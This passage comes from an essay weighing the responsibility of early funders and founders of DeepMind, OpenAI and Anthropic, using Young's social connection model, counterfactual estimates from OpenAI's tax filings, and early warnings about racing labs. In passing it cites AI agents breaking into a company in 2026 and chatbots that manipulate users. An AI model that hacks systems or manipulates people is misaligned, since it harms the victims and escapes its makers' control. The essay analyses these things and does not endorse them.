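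Thompson wants organisations to appoint independent overseers who know the organisation well, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nobody fixes a fault. He admits that independence and knowledge can conflict, since overseers learn a lot from friends inside. Open Philanthropy had many friends inside OpenAI, which made it less independent. Tallinn protected his independence by declining a seat on Anthropic's board, but he gave up the knowledge of the company that a director would have.

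### A duty without blame

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) supports a gentler view of early funders' responsibility. In it, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked what people in rich countries owe to the sweatshop workers who make their clothes. The American retailer J. C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers, many with subcontractors, in over 80 countries, so a shopper can't trace what her purchase did to any particular worker.

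Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, we look for the people whose voluntary acts caused a harm and blame them unless they have an excuse. She would reserve this model for managers who intimidate their workers and for states that fail to enforce their own labour laws. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help keep an unjust system going shares a duty to change it. She thinks it is usually wrong to blame people as remote as the shopper, but that we shouldn't let them say the injustice has nothing to do with them.

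If early funders are like Young's shoppers, they aren't to blame for what the labs do, but they have to help change the conditions under which the labs compete. Factory owners tell Young that they can't afford to treat workers better than their competitors do, and AI companies talk about safety in much the same way. The usual answer for factories is a minimum standard set by the state, so that less scrupulous employers can't undercut decent ones. Amodei argues for limits on the whole AI industry on the same grounds.

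Investing in a new lab isn't much like buying a shirt, however. Young excuses the shopper from blame because her contribution can't be traced among millions of others. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, which had a short list of other investors, and the company said publicly what it meant to build. His contribution is much easier to trace than the shopper's, which brings him closer to the people Young would judge under the liability model.

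A review essay, *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, questions whether blame must be limited to a few people, even in the clothing industry. Several people can be liable for one harm, as Parfit's two gunmen are, and the essay adds that finding one of them liable does not excuse the others. It also separates blame from responsibility for putting things right, so an early funder could owe money or effort even if nobody could show he was at fault.

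Young would give heavier duties to people who have more power, gain more from the system or can more easily organise others. The founders and funders rank high on all three, and those still holding Anthropic shares have gained a great deal. Under Young's view they would still have heavy duties, but people could discuss what they should do next without first agreeing on what they did wrong.

### The view that the labs have done more good than harm

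Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think the founders deserve thanks. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. If he is right, the people who wanted a pause, rather than the founders, should explain themselves.

This argument depends a great deal on how large the danger is. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that the founders brought it forward by a year. They would have saved 6 million lives. But suppose the hurry also added a chance, p, of killing all eight billion people alive. Counting only these lives, the hurry was worth it if:

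p × 8,000,000,000 < 6,000,000

p < 0.00075

If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, hurrying it by a year would be justified only if the added danger were less than about one chance in 1,300. The tenth is a guess, but even if AI could prevent half of all deaths, the limit would be only about one in 270. The added danger would exceed the first limit if hurrying by a year accounted for even a hundredth of the 10 per cent risk that Hubinger fears. An accelerationist therefore can't rely on the benefits alone, but must also believe that people like Hubinger are badly wrong.

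Andreessen does believe this. He has written that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster is. But a system doesn't have to be alive to do something its makers didn't want, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed. Those incidents make it harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as a confusion about living machines, though they don't prove that extinction is likely.

Founders who believed the danger was large cannot easily defend themselves on the grounds that it was tiny, even if that turns out to be true. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd, thinking it may be loaded, has done something wrong even if it was empty. Founders who feared AI need a justification that makes sense given what they feared.

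Altman has suggested that accelerating AGI may deserve praise. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky thinks this work could kill everyone. But Altman's stated reason was that AI would probably be safest if it came soon and then improved gradually.

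One argument that founders and early funders have little to answer for is that if researchers had waited until computers were much more powerful, the first advanced systems might have improved suddenly, leaving people little time to adapt. The argument is serious, but it works best if the supply of computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and the labs' success has led companies to build far more of it. Starting early may have given people more time to adapt to weak systems but less time before dangerous ones arrive.

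Altman's remark also shows that people can agree about how the labs came about and disagree about whether that was good. Ellen blames the safety community for helping to start the labs, while Altman praises its best-known member for the same thing.

A more cautious defence is that somebody was going to build AGI, and the world is better off with people who worry about it in charge. Without Yudkowsky and the people he influenced, the leading lab might have been part of a bank, or of a technology company whose managers thought the subject was silly. Google accepted DeepMind's conditions, which Facebook had refused, and Anthropic held back Mythos. The heads of the leading labs would also probably not be talking about a joint slowdown if none of them had taken the danger seriously.

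The careful founders sold their labs to the large companies or took their money, so they didn't keep those companies out. A careful lab doesn't make AI development safer if it only adds another competitor to the race. The defence therefore needs evidence that the careful labs replaced careless ones or changed how they behave. Good evidence could justify founding a lab, though the founders might still have a duty to repair harm.

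### Critics who care about other harms

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the centre of the debate. It argues that this focus lets AI companies look responsible by paying for safety research while avoiding accountability for harm happening now.

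They give an economic reason why companies might prefer to talk about extinction. The fear costs companies nothing if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on discrimination, data centres or the working conditions of people who train AI could cost companies money much sooner.

Loi and colleagues also distrust calculations like the one about hurrying by a year. The probabilities in them are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and once a calculation includes the loss of all future generations, that loss outweighs almost any present wrong. The warning is fair and applies to Andreessen's side as much as to Hubinger's. Loi and colleagues are similarly sceptical of promises that AI will make up for the harm it does. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it uses. Loi and colleagues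 ask what happens if the hoped-for solutions come too late, or do nothing for places short of water.

Someone who thinks that extinction is a distraction can still hold founders such as Altman or Amodei responsible for a chatbot that manipulates its users or gives voters false information. The founders can't defend themselves by saying these harms are distant and uncertain, because their companies could do something about them now.

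It is hard to blame Tallinn, as an early funder, for the working conditions of people who label data years after his first investment, since the company's managers chose their suppliers. But Loi and colleagues also criticise the money and influence behind the focus on extinction, and they name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. On this view, his donations to AI safety, which might otherwise count in his favour, would be part of what he has to answer for.

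That goes too far unless worrying about extinction draws attention away from other harms. Loi and colleagues show that a lot of money has gone to safety research, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy. They don't show that this money would otherwise have gone to their own causes. The two kinds of harm are also becoming harder to separate. When OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in 2026, that company was a present victim of the loss of control that people like Tallinn had warned about.

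## How much difference the early money and the foundings made

If Tallinn, Musk and the others had stayed out, AI agents might still have broken into a company in 2026, or nobody might have been able to build such agents until years later. There is no way to know which. But some of the funders have said what they think would have happened without them, and part of what they say can be checked against OpenAI's tax filings.

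How much difference early backers made depends on whether we are asking about money, founding, recruiting or reputation. One donor's dollar buys as much as another's, but a famous researcher is harder to replace, and so is an investor whose name reassures nervous applicants. Critics and defenders often address different questions, with critics pointing to everything that followed from the founding of OpenAI and defenders pointing to how small one cheque was.

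### The grant to OpenAI

The most confident estimate comes from Moskovitz, who with his wife is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. He was replying to a question on an online forum about how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%".

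He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward both its next fundraising, which came in 2019, and the creation of its for-profit company. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more.

OpenAI had existed for over a year when Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017, so Moskovitz is clearly right that OpenAI would have started anyway. When OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It is harder to say how fast OpenAI would have grown without the grant.

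ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the charity's tax filings, shows that OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered just over a third of that. OpenAI ended the year with net assets of $7.1 million. If the first instalment arrived in 2017, then without it or a replacement, and with the same spending, OpenAI's liabilities would have exceeded its assets by about $2.9 million at the end of the year. In 2018 it spent $51.5 million and finished with net assets of $2.2 million, about two weeks' spending. OpenAI was spending money almost as fast as it came in, so without the grant it would soon have had to cut spending or find other funding. That fits Moskovitz's guess that it would have turned to investors earlier.

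Moskovitz also thinks OpenAI would easily have found other funders. By his account, Altman wasn't pleading for money, and was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but didn't mind if it didn't. Another user questioned why OpenAI would then have offered a board seat, if it could have raised money without giving up so much. Moskovitz replied that young companies normally give seats to major investors, and that this does little harm unless the two sides are hostile. That seems a fair answer for 2017, although Altman had reason to see it differently after the board dismissed him in 2023.

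Moskovitz is less convincing when he says OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the money its original funders, including Musk, had promised, which was up to $1 billion. OpenAI could not have relied on the full amount if the donors stopped giving after the first $100 million. Contributions to the charity from 2016 to 2019 came to about $130 million, presumably including Open Philanthropy's $30 million, and Musk resigned from the board in February 2018.

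OpenAI may have had another large donor. Its *Schedule O*, an attachment to its tax return, mentions a $20 million pledge from 2017 that OpenAI did not receive until 2018, but doesn't name the donor. The sum equals the last two instalments of Open Philanthropy's grant, so this may be the same money arriving faster than planned. If it came from somebody else, OpenAI had another supporter on about the same scale, and Open Philanthropy was easier to replace than its share of the budget suggests.

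Open Philanthropy said that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's funding, but that it was comfortable making this grant because OpenAI had other significant sources. The filings broadly support this, since $10 million was about 30 per cent of the contributions OpenAI received in 2017, which is a large share but leaves most of the money coming from others.

### Research as draws from an urn

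Even if OpenAI would have survived without the grant, it might not have succeeded. Another user made this objection to Moskovitz by comparing research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a very impressive AI model. A lab with more money gets more draws. Without the grant, OpenAI might have run out of money before it had anything good enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

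On these figures, $30 million buys 30 draws. How much they help depends on how many draws the lab could already afford. If the lab has M million dollars from other people, the grant raises its chance of at least one winning ball by:

0.99^M − 0.99^(M + 30)

If the lab has no other money, the grant adds about 26 percentage points. If it has $100 million, roughly what OpenAI received from other donors by the end of 2019, the grant adds about 10 points. If it has $1 billion, the grant adds almost nothing, because the lab would nearly always win without it. The user who proposed the urn conceded that the effect would be small for a lab with access to much more money. So the objection is strong if we count only the donations that arrived, but very weak if we count the donations people had promised.

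Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He said OpenAI would not have needed a model worth a billion dollars to keep going, only enough progress to raise another $30 million at whatever price investors would accept. As a director of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its life, he had watched it raise money many times. All it needed was some smaller milestones and somebody who got excited about the story.

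This is a good argument that OpenAI would have survived, but it doesn't settle whether the lab would have made its breakthroughs. Vicarious kept raising money but never built anything like GPT-3. A lab that has to spend more time pleasing investors, or that drops an expensive experiment after one disappointing result, can stay open for years and still miss the most important discovery. On the other hand, the urn analogy makes research look more like luck than it is. OpenAI's researchers learned from each attempt, so they would not have chosen the next one at random.

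### A worked estimate

We can roughly estimate how much the grant accelerated AI by multiplying the time it paid for by the chance that nobody else would have paid, and by the share of OpenAI's delay that would have slowed the whole field too. Only the time can be looked up. Fowler's figures for 2017 imply that $30 million covered about 11 months of OpenAI's spending. The tax filing gives slightly lower total spending, which makes it about 12½ months.

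For illustration, suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would have paid. Suppose also that if OpenAI had fallen behind, a fifth of its delay would have passed to everyone else, because Google and others were working on similar things. Then the expected acceleration is:

382 days × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 8 days

The two probabilities are invented, and the answer changes a lot if we change them.

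| Assumption changed | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | About 8 days |
| Spending at the 2018 rate, so the grant paid for 7 months | About 4 days |
| 1 per cent chance that nobody else would have paid | About 18 hours |
| 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have paid | About 5 weeks |
| A twentieth of the delay passes to the field | About 2 days |
| All of the delay passes to the field | About 5 weeks |
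| All three at the low end | Under 3 hours |
| Both probabilities at the high end | About 6 months |

A range from under three hours to six months is too wide to be much use as a measurement. It does rule out an acceleration of several years from this grant alone, unless the money was decisive for a breakthrough that no one else would have made for a long time.

The urn suggests how to include that possibility. Suppose that without the money OpenAI would have been 10 percentage points less likely to make its breakthrough, and that the whole field would then have been a year behind. With the same 10 per cent chance that nobody else would have paid, this adds:

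365 days × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 4 days

The urn objection raises the estimate by about half. The objection would matter more if OpenAI's breakthrough had advanced the field by three years, or if other donors had been much less willing to step in.

Moskovitz doubts that the grant accelerated AI at all, and hopes that it slowed things down. This is less strange than it sounds. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2019 explains that OpenAI created its for-profit company to help it rapidly increase its spending on computing and talent. If the grant let OpenAI put that off, it may have delayed the moment when the really large sums arrived. Suppose there was a 25 per cent chance that refusing the grant would have brought the company forward by six months, and that a fifth of this again passed to the field. Then the grant slowed the field by:

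182 days × 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 9 days

That would cancel out the original eight days. But it assumes that investors would have been as generous in 2018 as Microsoft was in the summer of 2019, when OpenAI had GPT-2 to show. Moskovitz himself suggested that with less money OpenAI might have raised a smaller sum at a lower valuation. The grant probably sped AI up a little, but this evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that.

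Some people think even a small acceleration is too much to accept. In another discussion of the grant, one person said it would be an amazingly good trade if AI as a whole went 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI became 5 per cent more focused on alignment. Another thought the true acceleration was probably far larger. He said that at 0.1 per cent his instinct would be to call the trade bad, though a decent argument could change his mind. Over ten years, 0.001 per cent is less than an hour, 0.1 per cent is nearly four days, and eight days is about 0.2 per cent. So if the estimate of eight days is right, the grant was justified only if the board seat achieved a good deal, and its visible results were thin.

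### What a good name was worth

Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI its approval, which may have mattered more than the money. Fowler based his complaint about recruiting on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards.

The tax filings give some idea of what those people would have been worth. In 2017 OpenAI paid several of its researchers around $500,000 each. If Open Philanthropy's approval brought in 20 such researchers for three years, and they would otherwise not have worked on making AI more capable, their labour was worth:

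20 × $500,000 × 3 = $30 million

That is as much as the grant. Those salaries were among the highest at OpenAI, so matching the grant would take more than 20 ordinary recruits. But good researchers are usually worth more to a lab than it pays them, or it wouldn't compete so hard to hire them.

One participant in the discussion of the grant guessed that people motivated by effective altruism, working at OpenAI, had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the effect of the money was tiny by comparison. He admitted that others he talked to put the effect of the staff lower, and that most of the staff in question would have been at OpenAI without the grant. If his range is right and the grant was responsible for 1 per cent of it, the grant's share is between 2 and 11 days, which is about as large as the effect of the money. A venture capitalist could have provided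 the money but, as with Tallinn, could not easily have replaced the funder's good reputation.

### Musk, Sutskever and Google

The founders of OpenAI had far more influence on events than Open Philanthropy did. The best evidence concerns the recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, a leading expert on neural networks who was working at Google in 2015. Musk wanted him to join OpenAI, while Hassabis, whose company Google had bought in 2014, wanted him to stay.

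Musk later described recruiting Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI as one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that Sutskever "went back and forth" before agreeing, and that getting him was "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". Musk said this in November 2023, when he was unhappy with OpenAI and had reason to stress how much it owed him. But Altman, who has called Musk a jerk, agrees that he was a "talent magnet" in the early days. Altman's account is stronger evidence than Musk's because Altman gained nothing by praising him.

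The money helped too. OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of everything it spent that year. Musk gave $38 million in all, nearly as much as OpenAI spent in its first two full years. Altman had money of his own and knew other rich people, so OpenAI might have managed without Musk's money. It is harder to think of someone else who could have talked Sutskever into leaving Google.

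If Sutskever had stayed at Google, though, he would presumably have gone on doing similar research, with more computing power. Musk thought at the time that Google probably had two-thirds of the world's AI researchers. That sounds more like an impression than a count, but Google certainly had a great many. Moving one of them to a new lab doesn't create research talent, so it speeds up the field only if he achieves more there or if the new lab makes the old one work faster.

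Google already had the knowledge and the people to build a chatbot like ChatGPT, and there are signs that ChatGPT's release made it move faster. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. In 2021 Google announced a chatbot, LaMDA, but did not open it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within ten weeks Google had announced a competing chatbot, Bard, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups.

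This is good evidence that OpenAI brought forward the release of chatbots and the rush of investment that followed. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI sped up the underlying research. Google would have kept improving its language models anyway, and might have kept them private for several more years to protect its search business, without making them much less capable. But most of the spending on computing since 2023 came after investors saw the demand for ChatGPT, and that spending has made the models more capable.

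Asked about the grant in an interview, Karnofsky guessed that if OpenAI had not existed, some other company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He may be right, but he didn't say when that company would have appeared. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but neither of them offers a calculation. Google had a working chatbot in 2021, so it is hard to believe that such a product would have arrived more than three or four years later without OpenAI. A delay of only a few weeks is also hard to believe, because Google had still not released its chatbot eighteen months later.

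If OpenAI as a whole sped up AI by one year, the eight days estimated for Open Philanthropy's grant would be about a fiftieth of that. Musk's share must be much larger, judged by either his money or his recruiting, and he has said that he accelerated AI. Nobody can state the founders' shares exactly, because OpenAI may have needed both Musk and Altman, in which case each would be responsible for the whole year.

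### DeepMind and the labs that followed

DeepMind's first investment was small, but it may have been the hardest to replace, because few investors wanted to pay for AGI in 2010. If Thiel had turned the founders down, they might have had to wait a year or two, or take university jobs. By the time Tallinn's fund and Musk invested, DeepMind had other backers and something to show, so their money made less difference to whether it survived.

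DeepMind also influenced which labs were founded next. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was worried not only by Page's attitude to safety but also because Google had bought DeepMind and had almost unlimited money. Without DeepMind, he would have had less to worry about. And without OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist, at least in its present form, because its founders were working at OpenAI when they encountered the problem they wanted to solve.

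The chances at each link multiply. Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is an even chance that DeepMind would have failed without its first investor, and an even chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind. Then there is one chance in four that both OpenAI and Anthropic depended on Thiel's £1.4 million. An early investor can therefore have a large effect on history with a very small sum, although he could hardly have predicted it.

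But Google was becoming a leader in AI without DeepMind. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever, showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. Google hired all three in 2013, the year before it bought DeepMind. Without DeepMind, Musk could still have quarrelled with Page about the future of humanity at that birthday party, and he might have founded OpenAI because of Google's other researchers. So the chance that OpenAI depended on DeepMind may be less than even.

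The distrust that led to OpenAI and then to Anthropic also created competitive pressure that the founders did not want. In his conversation with Mallaby, Mounk observed that Anthropic had in some ways become the leading AI company. Anthropic did not start the race that followed ChatGPT, since it had no chatbot on the market when ChatGPT came out. But other companies now have to keep up with Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google, which gives them another reason not to slow down.

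### Anthropic's first round

Tallinn claims that Anthropic didn't need his money, and points out that venture capitalists funded several other companies that people left OpenAI to found. Ellen first argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time raising money. After Tallinn replied, Ellen accepted that venture capitalists were already interested enough, even in the year before ChatGPT, that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

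Tallinn's main critic conceded the point, which counts in Tallinn's favour, and other evidence supports it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined the Series A, so the round appealed to at least one investor from the mainstream technology industry. The founders had also just built the most impressive language model in the world.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose head worried about AI, supplied 86 per cent of Anthropic's next round, which is a little odd if venture capitalists were so eager to invest. Perhaps Anthropic preferred an investor that accepted shares without votes, which would fit Tallinn's view of why it had chosen him and Moskovitz. If so, the rounds don't show how much ordinary investors would have paid.

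Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in February 2025, had raised $2 billion by July. Andreessen's venture capital firm led the round, which valued the company at $12 billion. This shows that people who leave OpenAI can raise money from investors who aren't worried about extinction. It is weaker evidence that they could have done so in 2021, because investors had not yet seen OpenAI succeed with ChatGPT.

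If venture capitalists would have replaced Tallinn's money within a few months, it can't have brought Anthropic forward by more than that, and its effect on the whole field would have been smaller. Ellen's better argument, which doesn't depend on money, is that Anthropic could have lost much of its base of support if people worried about AI had thought harder about whether to support another lab. Anthropic would then have had fewer recruits. Tallinn isn't sure whether his name helped with recruiting.

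The strongest reason to think Tallinn's name helped Anthropic is that the company approached smaller investors such as Dai. If Dai is right that these investors would have had no votes, Anthropic had little to gain from them except their money and support. It would hardly have approached them for money if it could raise as much as it liked from venture capitalists. So if Tallinn is right that the money was easy to find, it seems more likely that Anthropic wanted his name.

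Tallinn's name may not have been decisive in attracting people to Anthropic. The seven founders had their own reputations among people who worry about AI, and many of the early staff knew them personally. Someone who trusted Dario Amodei and Chris Olah might have joined them whoever the investors were. Tallinn says that when he tries to imagine a world in which he declined to invest, he doesn't find it obviously better, though he adds that the difference may only appear later.

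### What would narrow the range

The chance that nobody else would have paid is the easiest of these numbers to improve, because the evidence probably exists. Anthropic must know which investors asked to join its Series A and were turned away. Tallinn is right about the money if venture capitalists offered several times the $124 million, and wrong if the founders approached them and got little.

Moskovitz could do something similar for OpenAI by publishing the messages he reread. Musk's lawsuit has also made many of the founders' emails public. The most relevant are those from 2017 and 2018 about how many months of money they had left and whom else they had asked for funding. An email in which Altman treats the grant as a pleasant extra would support Moskovitz, while a proposal to cancel the language models for lack of money would support the urn.

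The companies that other people left OpenAI to found before ChatGPT would be a fairer comparison for Anthropic than Thinking Machines Lab is. If those companies, with less famous founders, raised large sums from ordinary investors in 2020 and 2021, Anthropic could surely have done so too. If only some of them had investors known for worrying about AI, one could also compare how easily the two groups recruited.

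A researcher could measure the effect of the investors' reputation by asking Anthropic's first hundred employees why they joined, but their memories would be imperfect, and people like to think they made up their own minds. Asking people who turned down offers would also help, since they would be more willing to say that the investors' names had not impressed them.

The share of a lab's delay that passes to the whole field will be the hardest estimate to improve. Google's internal plans for LaMDA in 2021 and 2022 would help, because they might show whether the company meant to release a chatbot in 2023 anyway or had no date in mind. But plans change, Google's plans after 2020 were already a response to GPT-3, and no document can show what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

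Some of the good that early funders did may also be hidden. One forum user remembered hearing that Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board had led to improvements at the company, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented anyone from describing them. This claim is second-hand, and nobody can check it. If it is true, the agreement is now hurting the reputation of the people who signed it.

### Why 2026 is a poor guide to 2015

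In 2026 several companies can build models of roughly the same ability, and the lead passes from one to another within months. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its competitors would have replaced its best model by next year. This does not show that labs never mattered much, or that somebody else would have taken OpenAI's place in 2015.

There are many leading AI labs today partly because of what the early labs did. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could name only two labs that clearly fitted its plans, OpenAI and DeepMind. It thought Vicarious might be a third but did not know enough about it to be sure. With so few labs, removing one would have left a large gap, and few others were ready to fill it.

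The early labs have since shown others what works by publishing many of their methods, and the success of ChatGPT persuaded investors to fund competitors. The labs also trained the people who now run some of those competitors. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's best-paid researchers in 2017, later moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab. Neither of those companies would exist if nobody had founded OpenAI.

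How easily someone could be replaced today matters if she is deciding now whether to quit a lab or sell her shares. The effect of a decision made in 2015 depends on who else was ready then, and hardly anyone but Google was. Google could have done most of the research, but it had much less reason to hurry.

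## What could be known at the time, and whether the outcome should count

Nobody who backed OpenAI in 2015 could have known how much it would make Google hurry. But people were already writing about the danger of a race between AI labs, and some of them had OpenAI in mind. Their warnings help show whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have expected it from what was known at the time. A funder who could have foreseen the harm is more responsible for it than one who had no warning.

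### The warnings about OpenAI

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to make its work available to everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex. He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atom bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts, but a mistake in building it blows up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they send the plans to every household, and within a week both halves of the world have been destroyed.

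Alexander then described a race between Dr Good and Dr Amoral. Dr Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral just wants to finish first, and because testing is slow, he wins any fair race. If Dr Good publishes his results as he goes, Dr Amoral can download them and skip the testing, so the speed of development depends on the most careless person in the world. Alexander accepted that openness would prevent anyone from dominating everyone else by owning the only powerful AI, but he thought this benefit could justify openness only if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it.

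Altman had made the opposing case in an interview that Alexander quoted. He thought that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor, as the decent majority of people do now. He also said that OpenAI, unlike Google, had no shareholders to make money for.

Alexander thought a race had already begun, so he was not predicting that OpenAI would start one. People in the field had given him the impression that careless teams were rushing ahead, and he suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people trying to keep up. He also hoped that its founders, who knew the arguments about AI risk, had thought of something he hadn't.

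The founders knew of the objection. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI has since published, Sutskever accepted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. His reasoning answers the worry about openness but not the worry that another strong lab would make everyone hurry.

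The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried that labs would rush. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) expected openness to speed up AI only modestly, though this would still leave the world less time to prepare. He thought the larger danger was that no lab would get far ahead if they all had the same algorithms. Suppose a lab has built a very capable AI and needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. With a long lead, it can take the six months. In a close race, Bostrom argued, waiting would let a less careful competitor take the lead, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A lab would also lose its lead in a close race if its safety measures made its AI a hundred times slower.

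Hibbard (2016) defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a direct reply to Alexander, and hoped that public opinion would turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed among themselves, and that many were justifiably afraid of a few people gaining the power to create AGI and choose its values. So a funder who read widely in 2016 would have found thoughtful people arguing both for and against openness.

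Open Philanthropy certainly knew about the argument. The page announcing its 2017 grant lists three sources, Alexander's essay and two of OpenAI's own statements. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and to safety groups before deciding. But in its published reasons it discussed only whether AI should be spread widely or kept secure, not whether funding a second leading lab might start a race with DeepMind. It may have considered this privately, since it said that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be too difficult.

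Benjamin Hoffman, a former housemate of Christiano's, made the missing objection soon after the grant. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work. He thought that now that DeepMind had a credible competitor, each lab might skip some checks for fear that the other would finish first, and would hurry more when it saw the other hurrying. Hoffman had talked to many people who worried about AI and found none who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

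His readers raised good objections. One pointed out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, so there had never been a two-lab race. Another agreed that a race was coming but thought OpenAI had contributed very little to it compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. This reader expected governments to respond because AlphaGo had humiliated the best players in countries where Go is very important. A third said that OpenAI was by then open in name only.

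Hoffman wrote after Open Philanthropy had made the grant, but he relied almost entirely on public information, so Open Philanthropy could have thought of the same objection.

### What Tallinn could know in 2021

By the time Tallinn invested in Anthropic, he could also consider OpenAI's record, not just arguments. OpenAI had created a for-profit company and taken Microsoft's money, and its safety-minded researchers were leaving to start a competitor. The debate had also continued. The title of an August 2020 LessWrong post, which linked to Hoffman's, was a question about whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk.

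Tallinn called the founding of Anthropic "proliferation" in April 2023, two years after the investment and five months after ChatGPT came out. According to Semafor, he worried that another lab would add to the competition and so speed up development, as Hoffman had said about OpenAI. The remark suggests that Tallinn saw the problem at the time of the investment, but it is evidence of what he remembered thinking, and people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

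If he remembered correctly, he had less excuse than an ordinary investor, because he had identified the danger himself. Even if later events affected his memory, OpenAI's history was available to him when he decided.

### What people foresaw and what they missed

| What somebody expected | Who and when | The position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition would make careful teams hurry | Alexander, 2015, and Hoffman, 2017 | Heads of several labs called the race dangerous |
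| A lab in a close race could not safely pause alone | Bostrom, 2016 | Amodei proposed limits that depended on the whole industry |
| OpenAI would have no shareholders to enrich | Altman, 2015 | OpenAI had a for-profit company with Microsoft as an investor |
| OpenAI's research probably had little to do with superintelligence | Hoffman, 2017 | OpenAI's models were among the most capable in the world |

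The critics were right about hurry and competition but much worse at predicting how fast AI would improve. Hoffman himself thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were not working on anything relevant to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In that case, he expected OpenAI to do a different harm, drawing money and talent away from groups working directly on the problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to four such groups combined.

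They also did not foresee how successful the labs would be as businesses. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Hoffman's post, someone who had worked at a machine-learning start-up wrote that current models had trouble with fairly simple tasks such as understanding ordinary language. He and his colleagues couldn't imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a superintelligence. Another reader said that most researchers in the field regarded people who worried about it as cranks. ChatGPT came out less than six years later, but in 2017 most experts would have agreed with a funder who expected decades of quiet research.

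OpenAI's need for a rich investor was easier to foresee, though neither Alexander nor Hoffman mentioned it. Bostrom had pointed out that if labs share their algorithms, those with the most computing power and data will lead, and that the wealthy can buy computing power. Anyone who considered this alongside Altman's promise could have asked how a non-profit would pay for its computers.

If a funder should have expected a race, it isn't much of an excuse that he couldn't have expected one this big. A man who leaves a lit lamp next to a can of petrol and burns down the street is still responsible, even if he expected to lose only his shed. Courts usually treat carelessness the same way, asking whether a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not how much. Open Philanthropy has less excuse than most, because it made the grant as a bet that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important.

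Surprise is a better excuse when the harm differs in kind from what founders and funders were warned about. The warnings Musk had in 2015 were about losing control of a very powerful AI, or about malicious people getting hold of one. They would not have led him to expect a chatbot that manipulates lonely users, so he is less responsible for that than the managers who released it.

### Why the past looks predictable

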